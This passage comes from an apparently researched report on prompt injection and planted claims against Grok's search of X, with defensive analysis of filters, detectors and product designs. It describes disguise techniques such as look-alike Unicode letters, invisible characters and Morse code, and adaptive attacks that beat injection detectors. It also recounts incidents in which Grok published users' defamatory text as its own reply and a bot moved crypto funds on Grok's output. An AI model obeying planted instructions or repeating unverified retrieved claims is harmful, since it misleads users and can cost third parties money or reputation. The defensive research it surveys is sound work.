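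0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss what to do with the rest, which was worth about $31,000 to $40,000 at CryptoSlate's valuation. According to the AI Incident Database, the recipient reportedly sold the coins soon after the transfer, and the linked funds were later "returned or converted". Recovering the funds therefore depended on the recipient's choices. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a similar estimate of the loss, $150,000 to $200,000. Its summary is AI-generated from news reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

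### August 2026: profile text repeated on request

In August 2026, X users got Grok to publish defamatory and violent statements about Musk in public replies. They wrote the statements in their own profiles and asked Grok to repeat the profile text word for word, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. Screenshots spread widely. The replies soon disappeared, and X banned some of the accounts.

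The evidence for this incident is weaker than for the other three. It comes from two articles in a tabloid, and xAI had made no formal statement when they appeared. Neither article reports how many users tried the trick or how often Grok refused.

They do report Grok's own explanation, that it had suffered a "prompt-injection glitch", but this isn't independent evidence. A language model has no reliable record of how it produced an earlier reply, and Grok may have repeated the explanation that people on X were already giving.

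The explanation also doesn't match the rest of the account. According to IBTimes UK, users openly asked Grok to copy some text, and it did. The profiles didn't need to contain instructions to the model. As in the link scam, the user's request was simple and Grok answered it accurately. But Grok published the words under its own name without checking what they said, which was the mistake. A reader who saw only a screenshot of the reply could take them for Grok's own claim.

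The reply did harm because it was public. A private chatbot that repeated the same words would have shown them only to the person who wrote them. Screenshots of the reply can remain after it is deleted.

### Grok's replies as material for later answers

Bankrbot read Grok's reply within the same exchange. A reply can also stay on X, where a later search might find it. If Grok repeats the false ferry report to someone who asks about it, that reply is a new post with the same claim from a better-known account.

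Nobody appears to have published a search record of Grok retrieving one of its own replies, so this step is a well-supported inference. Bobek and colleagues collected Grok's replies through X's search interface for developers, which shows that X makes them searchable. Grok's own search may use a different index or leave them out. But the rule in Grok 4's system prompt about rejecting vulgar earlier Grok output would make little sense if its searches never returned earlier Grok output.

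The surname search comes closest to a documented case, because it found a meme about Grok's own public replies. xAI responded with an instruction, which Willison quoted, telling Grok not to search for or trust outside sources about its identity. The instruction doesn't cover questions about other subjects, such as ferries.

Repeated replies could make a planted claim look better supported than it is. Suppose 200 people ask Grok about the ferry report and 50 of the answers repeat it. X then contains 50 more posts making the claim, all based on one stranger's post. Repetition by even one user swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, so the 50 posts coming from a single account might not reduce their effect, though Grok's replies would vary in wording. The other 150 answers might contradict the report, and a later search could find those instead.

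Public replies also make a planted post harder to undo, because Grok's answers to it are separate posts that someone has to find and delete too.

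## Why harmful posts are hard to filter out

A platform or an assistant's operator can try to filter out planted posts at four points: when someone publishes a post, when the search engine indexes it, when a search returns it to the assistant, and when the assistant has finished its answer. An early filter protects everyone who might later ask, but it has to sort an enormous number of posts before anyone knows which questions they will help answer. A late filter has far less to check and can compare a post with the question, but it has to finish while the user waits.

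### Screening a whole feed

Suppose people publish 500 million posts and 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, which makes 5,000 harmful posts. The platform runs every post through a detector with 99% recall, meaning that it catches 99% of the harmful posts, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The result is

0.99 × 5,000 = 4,950 correct flags

0.01 × 499,995,000 ≈ 5,000,000 false alarms

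Only about one in 1,000 flagged posts is actually harmful, because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to 1. Catching every harmful post would add only 50 correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 without the filter missing more harmful posts.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it deletes them all, it silences millions of honest people. If employees review each one for 30 seconds, the work takes about 42,000 hours, or a full workday for more than 5,000 people. A milder option is to leave flagged posts up for human readers but keep them out of the assistant's index. The assistant then loses 1% of the honest posts, which would hardly matter on a busy topic.

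### How common planted instructions are

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, but it is close to the best count for the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages came from October 2025 data in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43%) as real instructions to an AI system. The same phrases also appear in tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

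Few of these cases resembled a planted post. Site operators had put 80.6% of the instructions on their own pages, while comments and other user contributions accounted for only 220, on 127 pages. The researchers also searched two other sources and sorted the combined 15,387 instructions by purpose, giving some more than one label. The largest group, 8,469 instructions, told the model to produce garbage such as random numbers. Thousands more told AI crawlers not to reuse the content or were meant to expose bots. Only 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or website, the goal of most of the promotional attacks described earlier.

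Google ran a similar search on several monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were again harmless texts about prompt injection. Google gave no total, but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It mostly found individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks, and few sophisticated attacks. Search Engine World covered Google's post of 23 April 2026 under a more dramatic headline than the post supports, *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*.

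Neither survey provides much evidence about X. Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips sites with login walls or rules against crawling, and Google said it would study social media separately. Both surveys also began with known phrases, so they miss instructions in new wording and can't count planted claims at all. Harmful posts may therefore be much more common than 1 in 100,000. But even if 1 post in 1,000 were harmful, the detector in the example would produce 495,000 correct flags and almost 5 million false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be wrong.

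Figures are available for Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 that is unusual because AI agents write the posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,615,098 posts from its first 11 weeks. Of these, 9,247 (0.35%) matched at least one of 11 patterns associated with prompt injection, a far higher rate than on the web.

The Moltbook figure is a rough estimate, because Gautam and colleagues didn't measure how accurate their patterns were. Some of the patterns look for technical commands, which one agent might share with another for legitimate reasons. An attacker on Moltbook can also expect nearly every reader to be a machine, whereas on X most planted instructions would reach people, who would scroll past them.

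### Screening only the retrieved posts

A filter at retrieval has a much easier job. Suppose a search returns 20 harmless posts and the same detector checks each one. The chance that it removes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

so about 18% of answers lose an honest post. On average, the assistant loses 0.2 posts out of 20, and the remaining posts will often contain the same information. Many operators could tolerate that. With 44 posts, the number in one of xAI's sample outputs, the chance of losing at least one rises to 36%, but the assistant still has about 99% of its material.

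Flags are also more likely to be correct when a search returns a planted post. With one planted post among 20 harmless ones, the detector averages 0.99 correct flags and 0.20 false alarms, so about 83% of its flags are correct. Most searches return no planted post, and every flag in those is wrong. But each mistake now removes one post from one answer instead of silencing its author.

The loss could be more serious than the 18% figure suggests. On a topic with few posts, the missing post might be the only good one, such as the ferry company's own notice. The calculation also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but similar posts tend to cause the same mistake. When someone asks about an evacuation, the detector might remove several official warnings at once because they all tell people what to do.

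Retrieval is therefore the most promising place for a detector that works as well as the one in the example, but building such a detector is harder than deciding where to put it.

### Ordinary commands and false claims

Honest posts often contain commands. People tell each other to read a thread, boycott a shop or ignore a rumour, and some reply to suspected bots with a well-known injection phrase as a joke. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) classified 7,173 of 39,026 Moltbook posts (18.4%) as containing language that might lead another agent to act. A filter that removed every command would delete nearly a fifth of those posts. A better filter would have to determine whom a command addresses and what the writer wants, which is much harder than detecting imperative verbs.

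Even a perfect detector of instructions would let planted claims through. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) attributed 31.9% of the attacks they identified on Moltbook to social engineering (manipulating the target through deception or persuasion) and only 3.7% to prompt injection (planting instructions for the target to follow). *When Agents Talk* (2026) distinguished 74 classes of malicious activity on the same network, so a detector trained on one type of attack would miss many others.

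A fact-checking filter could catch false claims in posts only if it had a reliable source, and an assistant with that source could answer from it directly.

### Disguised text

Attackers can also hide an instruction from a filter while leaving it readable to the model. Stelzer used stylised letters, Rehberger tested invisible characters, and the message that moved money out of Grok's wallet was reportedly in Morse code.

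Stylised letters can get past filters because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several alphabets that look like Latin letters but have different numbers. A filter that searches for a phrase in plain letters won't match the same phrase in one of these alphabets. Software can convert many stylised letters back to plain ones before filtering, but the standard conversion doesn't change look-alikes from other scripts, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a". Operators also can't delete every invisible character, because some emoji and the normal spelling of Persian depend on them.

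Coded posts are harder to filter out. An operator can decode Morse and other common schemes before the filter runs, but an attacker can combine schemes or invent a variant. Running a detector on every post takes a lot of compute, so the detector will usually be a smaller model than the assistant and may fail to decode something the assistant can read. Research from August 2026 raised a similar concern about encrypted instructions, which a filter can't check without decrypting them.

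Disguising text can also make an attack easier to detect. Harmless posts rarely contain long runs of invisible characters, so a filter that looked for them would raise few false alarms. Stylised letters are a weaker sign of an attack, because many people use them in their names and posts.

Attackers have fewer ways to hide instructions on X than on a web page. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the injected instructions in their web study were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and others were in text that matched the background colour. Attackers posting on X can't add hidden page code or choose the text colour, so they rely mostly on unusual characters, codes and less visible fields such as the one in the link scam.

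### Tests against WARP

When Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested defences against their WARP attack, they found that a planted claim needs no disguise. They started with a common method for detecting poisoned text, which measures perplexity, or how hard each successive word is for a language model to predict. This can catch attacks like Phantom, whose optimised strings look like gibberish and so have high perplexity.

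The researchers tested three detectors on 300 snippets containing their planted text and 300 ordinary snippets of similar length. They scored each detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

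| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | How surprising the text is to a small, old model | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | How high each word ranks among the model's predictions | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | Surprise, compared across two versions of GPT-2 | 0.650 |

Even these weak scores depend on treating low perplexity as suspicious. A normal filter does the opposite and discards text with high perplexity. Because the planted text was more fluent than the ordinary comments, that filter would tend to remove honest comments and keep the advertisement. Its AUROC would be about 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, worse than guessing. An operator could reverse the filter, but it would then discard well-written honest posts, including official announcements.

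A language model could also judge each source before the assistant uses it. One extra call for every source would have raised the number of model calls by 33–61%, depending on the agent. Checking only user-generated pages would have added 7–11%, but an assistant that searches X would have to check every post, because all of them are user-generated. Checking several posts in one call would take fewer calls, but the attacker's text could still mislead the model checking it.

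Zhang and colleagues calculated what this screening would cost but not how many planted sentences it would catch. They doubted that a cheaper, specially trained detector would solve the problem. Nobody had a collection of comments labelled as planted or honest to train it on, attackers would keep changing their methods, and the detector might remove honest comments that happen to recommend a brand.

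Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack in the sense that the altered pages never reached the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent didn't search for replacements. The average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

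Users might lose more than that small drop suggests, because the researchers warn that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and is insensitive to which sources it used. A report on cancelling an internet contract might read just as well without the comment explaining which menu option reaches a human. A list of eight sites also misses other forums where strangers can post. For an assistant that searches X, blocking user-generated content would mean turning off the search.

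Checking the finished report didn't work either. For each successful attack, the researchers scored how similar in meaning the manipulated report was to a clean report on the same question. The average scores for the three agents were between 0.857 and 0.889. Pairs of clean reports on different questions within the same topic scored lower, between 0.723 and 0.796. The invented restaurant or dating app added so little text that the manipulated report still closely resembled the clean one.

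This comparison made the manipulated reports look especially normal, because two reports on the same question have more in common than reports on different questions. A stricter test would have compared them with two clean reports on the same question. But an operator answering a real user wouldn't know which report was clean anyway.

Filters that check the chatbot's finished answer work better when the text itself is harmful. They could block a known malicious link or a slur in a public reply, whoever wrote it first. They would miss a false claim that the ferry isn't running, because nothing in the wording is harmful.

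### Detectors against attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again, but many tests of detectors use a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. Four were detectors that screen text for injected instructions: Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor.

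The researchers tested the detectors on a simulated assistant that handled messages, travel bookings and office work. Planted text in the material it read tried to make it do something the user hadn't requested, such as sending an email. One language model wrote a version of the text, observed how the assistant and detector responded, and revised it, with up to 800 attempts per case. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant:

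| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts until first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard appeared to block the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 71% of cases. PIGuard's false alarms also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. The medians include only the cases in which the attack eventually worked.

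The attacking model tried codes, misspellings and foreign languages, but many successful texts were plain sentences that read like routine office notes. A detector can't flag those without also flagging many real notes. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, though they still considered detectors useful against careless attackers.

These attackers received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, while someone posting on X would see only Grok's answer. That person could still test different wordings, with little chance of anyone else noticing, by putting a rare keyword in each post and asking Grok about it. Making 20 to 50 attempts this way would take an afternoon.

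People were even better attackers than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 cases attempted by both the participants and the search, at least one participant succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search. These cases included defences other than detectors.

In the contest, attempts against Grok 4 succeeded 1.5% of the time without the detector PromptGuard and 8.9% of the time with it. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have made Grok weaker, so the difference probably comes from who made the attempts and how much they had practised. These rates are therefore a poor measure of PromptGuard's effect.

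The tests all involved instructions to take an action, so they don't show how detectors handle a planted claim. They do support the view of Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google and wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then move on.

### Filters by account, date and popularity

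An operator can also filter posts by account rather than by text. xAI lets developers restrict Grok's searches to at most 20 X accounts, or exclude at most 20, but not both in the same request. Restricting searches to permitted accounts is a much stronger defence than excluding accounts, because an excluded attacker can open another one. If a travel app searched only the accounts of the ferry companies and the coastguard, a stranger's false report would not appear in the results.

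Even a list of permitted accounts can let a false report through. The account and date limits apply to every keyword and semantic search, but not when Grok fetches a thread. If Grok finds the ferry company's post and opens the thread beneath it, it can read replies from anyone, including one where the attacker has put the false report.

A list of 20 accounts also suits only a narrow service, because nobody can choose in advance the right accounts for every storm, transfer rumour or local accident. Eyewitnesses, who are often the reason to search X, won't be on the list.

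Date limits help with questions about the past. A developer studying reactions to a rocket launch can exclude posts made after launch week, including later attempts to revise the account of what happened. The limits are too coarse for current events because xAI accepts only whole days in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). To exclude posts from the last hour, a developer must exclude all of today's posts, including those needed to answer a question about this morning's ferry.

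Requiring a minimum number of likes or replies would remove many posts from new accounts, but also the first honest reports of an accident, which have had no time to attract attention. Attackers can buy engagement or create it with bots, as the makers of the dose-tracking app on r/biohackers allegedly did. *Agents in the Wild* reports that harmful posts on Moltbook received six times as much engagement as normal ones, even though they had no such minimum to meet. Those reactions came from AI agents, so the figure may not apply to people. But an operator should check that popular posts are safer than others before using likes as a filter.

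### Rules and the speed of moderation

Large platforms have long had rules against spam and fake accounts. These can cover a company that uses bots to praise its own product, whether to influence people or an assistant. They are less useful against one person who posts a single false report in their own words. A rule against manipulating AI answers would also be hard to enforce, because moderators would have to work out whom the author meant to influence, and a post that calls a restaurant the best in Austin looks the same whether it was written to persuade people or Grok.

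Moderation also varies widely between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which well-organised communities moderated misinformation more actively, while others consistently upvoted material from unreliable sources. They also describe how an editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for over a decade. Even a platform with many volunteers checking articles, as Wikipedia has, can miss well-written falsehoods.

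On a live feed, moderators have to be quick as well as accurate. In the earlier storm example, a planted post stayed among the 20 newest results for only two minutes, so deleting it after an hour would prevent no exposure through that search. The planted post about the quiet ferry would have stayed there for ten hours. Deleting it after an hour would prevent about 90% of the exposure, if people ask at a steady rate.

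A platform could give moderators more time by keeping new posts out of the assistant's index for an hour. People could still read the posts in the meantime and report false ones. The delay would help most on quiet topics, where someone might recognise the false ferry report before Grok could use it. But it would also hide a real cancellation from Grok, and passengers on their way to the harbour would get an answer based on yesterday's timetable.

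## Defences in the model and in the product

Once a planted post gets past the filters and into the context window, the operator can still make the model less likely to follow its instructions or treat its claims as true, and can limit the harm from a bad answer.

### Rules in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is an extra sentence in the system prompt. In July 2025, after Grok 4 had given its surname as "MechaHitler", xAI added a rule for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. Willison quoted the rule from xAI's public code. It told Grok that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and instructed it to rely on the information it already had about itself and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because a user could get around the first version by requesting a search.

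The rule reduces both factors in the formula for a planted post. Treating the sources as unreliable makes Grok less likely to repeat what it reads, and not searching cuts exposure to zero. The ban on searching is the stronger protection, as long as Grok follows it.

xAI needed a separate rule for "What do you think?", the question that had sent Grok looking for Musk's opinions. It told Grok to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Neither rule would have helped with an invented hot-dog contest or a false ferry report. An operator has to notice or foresee each problem before it can write a rule, and the rule then covers only that kind of question.

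The identity rule also works only because Grok doesn't need to search to answer questions about itself. xAI can state in the system prompt that Grok has no surname, but it doesn't know whether a ferry is running. A general rule against trusting posts on X would make searching X pointless.

### Marking retrieved text as data

An operator can protect more questions at once by marking all retrieved text, so the model can tell it apart from the user's words. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout it, for example in place of every space. Encoding converts the text into a code that the model can read. In the system prompt, the operator explains the scheme and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

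Delimiting is the easiest to defeat. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can put it in a post, and the text after it will seem to come from outside the quotation. A symbol repeated throughout the quoted text is harder to get around.

Google adapted spotlighting for emails that Gemini reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a system that inserts a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body, because an attacker could control all three. On X, the same reasoning would apply to display names, profiles and the "From:" field below a video.

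Google's tests suggest that spotlighting, which was meant to help the model tell where text came from, helps mainly by breaking up the tokens of an injected command. This makes the model less likely to react to the command. The researchers expected spotlighting to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If the protection does come from breaking up commands, attackers can look for commands that still work when broken up.

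Spotlighting also has to preserve the meaning of the retrieved text so that the model can use it. A false report of engine trouble therefore reaches the model intact.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Marking helps only if the model has learned to act on it. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among sources that OpenAI researchers described in 2024. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a tool such as a search comes last. The developer trains the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked one. If a retrieved post contains an instruction to recommend a water taxi, the developer rewards the model for still answering the user's question about the ferry.

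Unlike xAI's identity rule, the hierarchy applies to every subject. But it works only if the model correctly identifies where text comes from, and Ye and colleagues found that models often treat tool output as the user's words because it reads like a user's message. The hierarchy also ranks only commands, so a model could follow it fully and still tell passengers that the ferry has broken down.

### Injection rates in developers' reports

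Some developers now publish how often injected instructions succeed against their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes most of the results below, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the one for Opus 4.8:

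| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the 15 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in

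1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

of cases, but the measured rate was 20%. Some test cases were evidently much easier to attack than others, so a low average can hide a few tasks on which the model is easy to steer.

In OpenAI's own tests, its three GPT-5.6 models ranked in the opposite order from the test Anthropic published. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI attacked Sol with GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks automatically. Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that arrived directly through chat. When the instructions were hidden in content that an AI agent processed, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

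Results also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

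Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the attacks' true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample with one attempt each, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

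xAI's published results got worse. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which the material an agent reads contains injected instructions. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 1% when it didn't. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published less than five months later, the rate was 33%.

xAI didn't explain the rise. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't describe the attacks, so the company may have used harder ones, or the model may have become easier to steer. The card credits safety training with greatly improving Grok's resistance to attacks but gives no injection rate from before that training. The result matters for X because xAI designed Grok 4.20 to run there, with a tool for analysing videos that people post.

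xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from July and August, contain no prompt-injection test at all. They do report on jailbreaks, but the Grok 4.5 card places those attacks in the user's message or the system prompt, and neither card mentions attacks in retrieved text. When xAI published the two cards, it had not yet added either model to Grok on X.

xAI isn't alone in leaving gaps. A VentureBeat comparison of the main developers' safety documents found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, and results for only one kind of task in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5.

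### What the injection tests leave out

These tests mostly measure whether a model follows a planted command. A model could score 0% on all of them and still treat every false post it retrieves as true.

xAI's recent model cards include several related tests, but these don't seem to fill this gap. The sycophancy test gives the model a question along with misleading context that comes from the user, not from a search. Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer in only 0.04% of cases. FalseClaimBench, in the Grok 4.5 card, checks whether the model claims to have done work that it hasn't. The factuality test compares the model's statements with "retrieved or known ground truth", so an answer that accurately repeats false retrieved material might pass.

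GPT-5.5's resistance to injected commands clearly doesn't carry over to false claims. Injected commands succeeded against it in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts. In experiments by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a single text claiming that the correct answer was outdated fooled it on 79% of questions. The tests differ in too many ways to compare these rates precisely. A developer could measure both rates by adding false posts to a saved set of search results, much as Shah and Ozgur did with their invented news articles.

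### Answering from each post separately

A system can limit the effect of a false claim without recognising it as false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question several times, each time reading only one retrieved passage or a small group of them. The system then combines the answers. A planted post can corrupt the answer based on its own passage or group, but not the other answers.

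The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which works when the possible answers are fixed in advance. The attacker can't change the outcome if

(votes for the leading answer) − (votes for the runner-up) > (number of planted posts)

where the votes on the left come only from honest posts.

Suppose a search returns ten posts about the ferry, two of them planted. The model answers "running" from six of the honest posts. The other two honest posts contain nothing useful, so it answers "I don't know", which doesn't count as a vote. The planted posts produce two votes for "not running". "Running" wins by six votes to two, and the attacker can't change that by rewriting the planted posts, because the attacker would still have only two votes.

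The guarantee depends on how many honest posts contain useful information. If only two of the eight mention today's sailings, the vote is tied at two each. Xiang and colleagues point out that when planted passages match or outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone.

Most answers aren't a choice between fixed options, and a simple vote would count "the ferry is running" and "sailings are normal" as different answers. RobustRAG can handle this by extracting keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword once per answer, so repeating a word 50 times in one post gains nothing. Keywords that appear in enough answers go to the model, which writes the final answer from them without seeing any of the posts. The minimum number of appearances is

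*μ* = min(*α* × *n*, *β*)

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and *α* and *β* are settings that the operator chooses. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 3. In the ferry example, *n* is 8, so *μ* is 2.4. The phrase "engine trouble" appears in only the attacker's two answers, and the system drops it.

This defence fails when a rare search keyword returns only the attacker's post, because *n* is then 1 and *μ* is 0.3, so every keyword from that post survives. Nine irrelevant posts in the results wouldn't help, because the model would answer "I don't know" for each of them. Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold when *n* is small so that the system doesn't discard everything. They don't try to protect questions for which useful honest passages are outnumbered.

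On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The other answers had no such guarantee, though they might still be correct under attack. RobustRAG cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%. The main tests assumed one malicious passage among ten and used models that are now old (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5).

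Assuming that few passages are malicious is reasonable for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top-ranked sites. It is much less reasonable for a live feed. If a search returns the 20 newest posts about a ferry that few people discuss, someone who publishes 11 in a row has a majority. Counting one vote per account would force the attacker to open 11 accounts, which is harder but still feasible. Honest people who share a false rumour would also get one vote each.

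RobustRAG also takes a lot of computation. With 44 retrieved posts, the model has to answer 44 times and then write a final answer. Putting the posts in groups of four cuts this to 11 answers plus the final one, but a single planted post can then spoil its whole group's answer. Reading posts separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need several of them, such as how a dispute developed over a day.

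### Limiting what an answer can do

An operator can assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the assistant can do. For example, loading images only from approved servers would have prevented the leak Rehberger demonstrated in 2024, even if Grok had followed his instructions. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported that a newer attack could still extract Grok users' chats. It argued that developers have to block harmful actions because they can't fix the underlying weakness in the model.

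Links need similar limits. Rehberger also examined how Grok's answers could contain clickable links to phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. A reply bot could publish only links that have passed the platform's usual checks, and none from unscanned fields. That would have blocked the scam with links beneath promoted videos. A link to a new malicious site might still pass, since a scanner can't recognise all of them.

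Programs that move money shouldn't treat a model's output as authorisation, as Bankrbot did when it transferred funds because of a public reply from Grok. A safer payment program would ask the wallet's owner to confirm the amount and recipient somewhere posts can't reach, such as the program's own app. The same applies to programs that publish posts based on a model's output. Grok's own account can't fully follow this rule because its purpose is to answer in public, but other programs can refuse to act on its posts.

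More elaborate designs keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before the system retrieves any text. A second model extracts the information the plan needs from the retrieved text, but it can't use any tools. Separate software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against security rules. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's related design, FIDES, uses information-flow control, which restricts where untrusted data may go.

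Suppose a user asks an assistant built this way to check whether the ferry is running and, if it isn't, to email their sister. The plan has three steps: search X, get a yes or no from the posts, and send the email if the answer is no. A planted instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger would fail, because the plan contains no such step and the model reading the post can't send anything. But a planted claim that the ferry has broken down can change the answer from yes to no, and the assistant would then send the sister false information in an email the user had authorised.

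Limits on actions are therefore most useful for assistants that handle money, accounts or private data. When an assistant only answers questions, the attacker wants to change the answer, and these limits do not prevent that.

### Declining, naming the source and searching less

An assistant can decline to answer when it has too little evidence. An operator could require posts from at least three accounts before the assistant states something as fact. A single post with a rare keyword would no longer be enough, though an attacker with three accounts could still meet the requirement. The rule would also suppress the first honest report of an accident, as would a minimum number of likes. If the assistant also declined to answer whenever posts disagreed, attackers would have an easier goal, because someone who wanted to hide a real cancellation would only have to post enough contradictory reports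 to stop it from answering.

The assistant can say who posted a claim and when, instead of stating the claim as fact. For example, it can write, "One account with no link to the ferry company posted at 8:10 that the ferry had engine trouble." That sentence is true even if the attacker made up the engine trouble, and it gives the reader a reason to check. Some readers will still take it as confirmation, so the assistant also has to make clear that it hasn't verified the report.

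Xiang and colleagues don't treat timestamps as reliable, because an attacker can manipulate them. This is a bigger problem on the web, where a site's owner can put any date on a page, than on X, which records the time of each post itself. Display names on X are less reliable than timestamps because users choose their own, so the assistant should also show the account's handle.

Finally, an operator can have the assistant search less often. The assistant doesn't need X to explain how tides work or to convert miles to kilometres, and searching for such answers only risks exposing it to posts that could steer it. xAI applied this idea to one subject when it instructed Grok not to search for its own identity. An operator could extend the rule to stable facts in general and have the assistant search X only when a question depends on recent events or on what people are saying.

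Successful attacks would probably fall by less than searches. An assistant that stopped searching for half of its questions would halve its exposure only if attackers had targeted both halves equally. Many attackers aim at new products, breaking news and obscure names, for which the assistant would still need to search. Relying on memory also risks outdated answers. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, but its pretraining data ended in January, and its later training used no data from after June. Without a search, it could confidently give a timetable that the ferry company had since replaced.

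## What retrieved posts are worth as evidence

An assistant that avoids unnecessary searches still has to search X to find out whether a ferry is running this morning. Ten posts reporting a breakdown may be strong evidence or worthless, depending on who wrote them and where the writers got their information.

### Relevance, popularity, citation and truth

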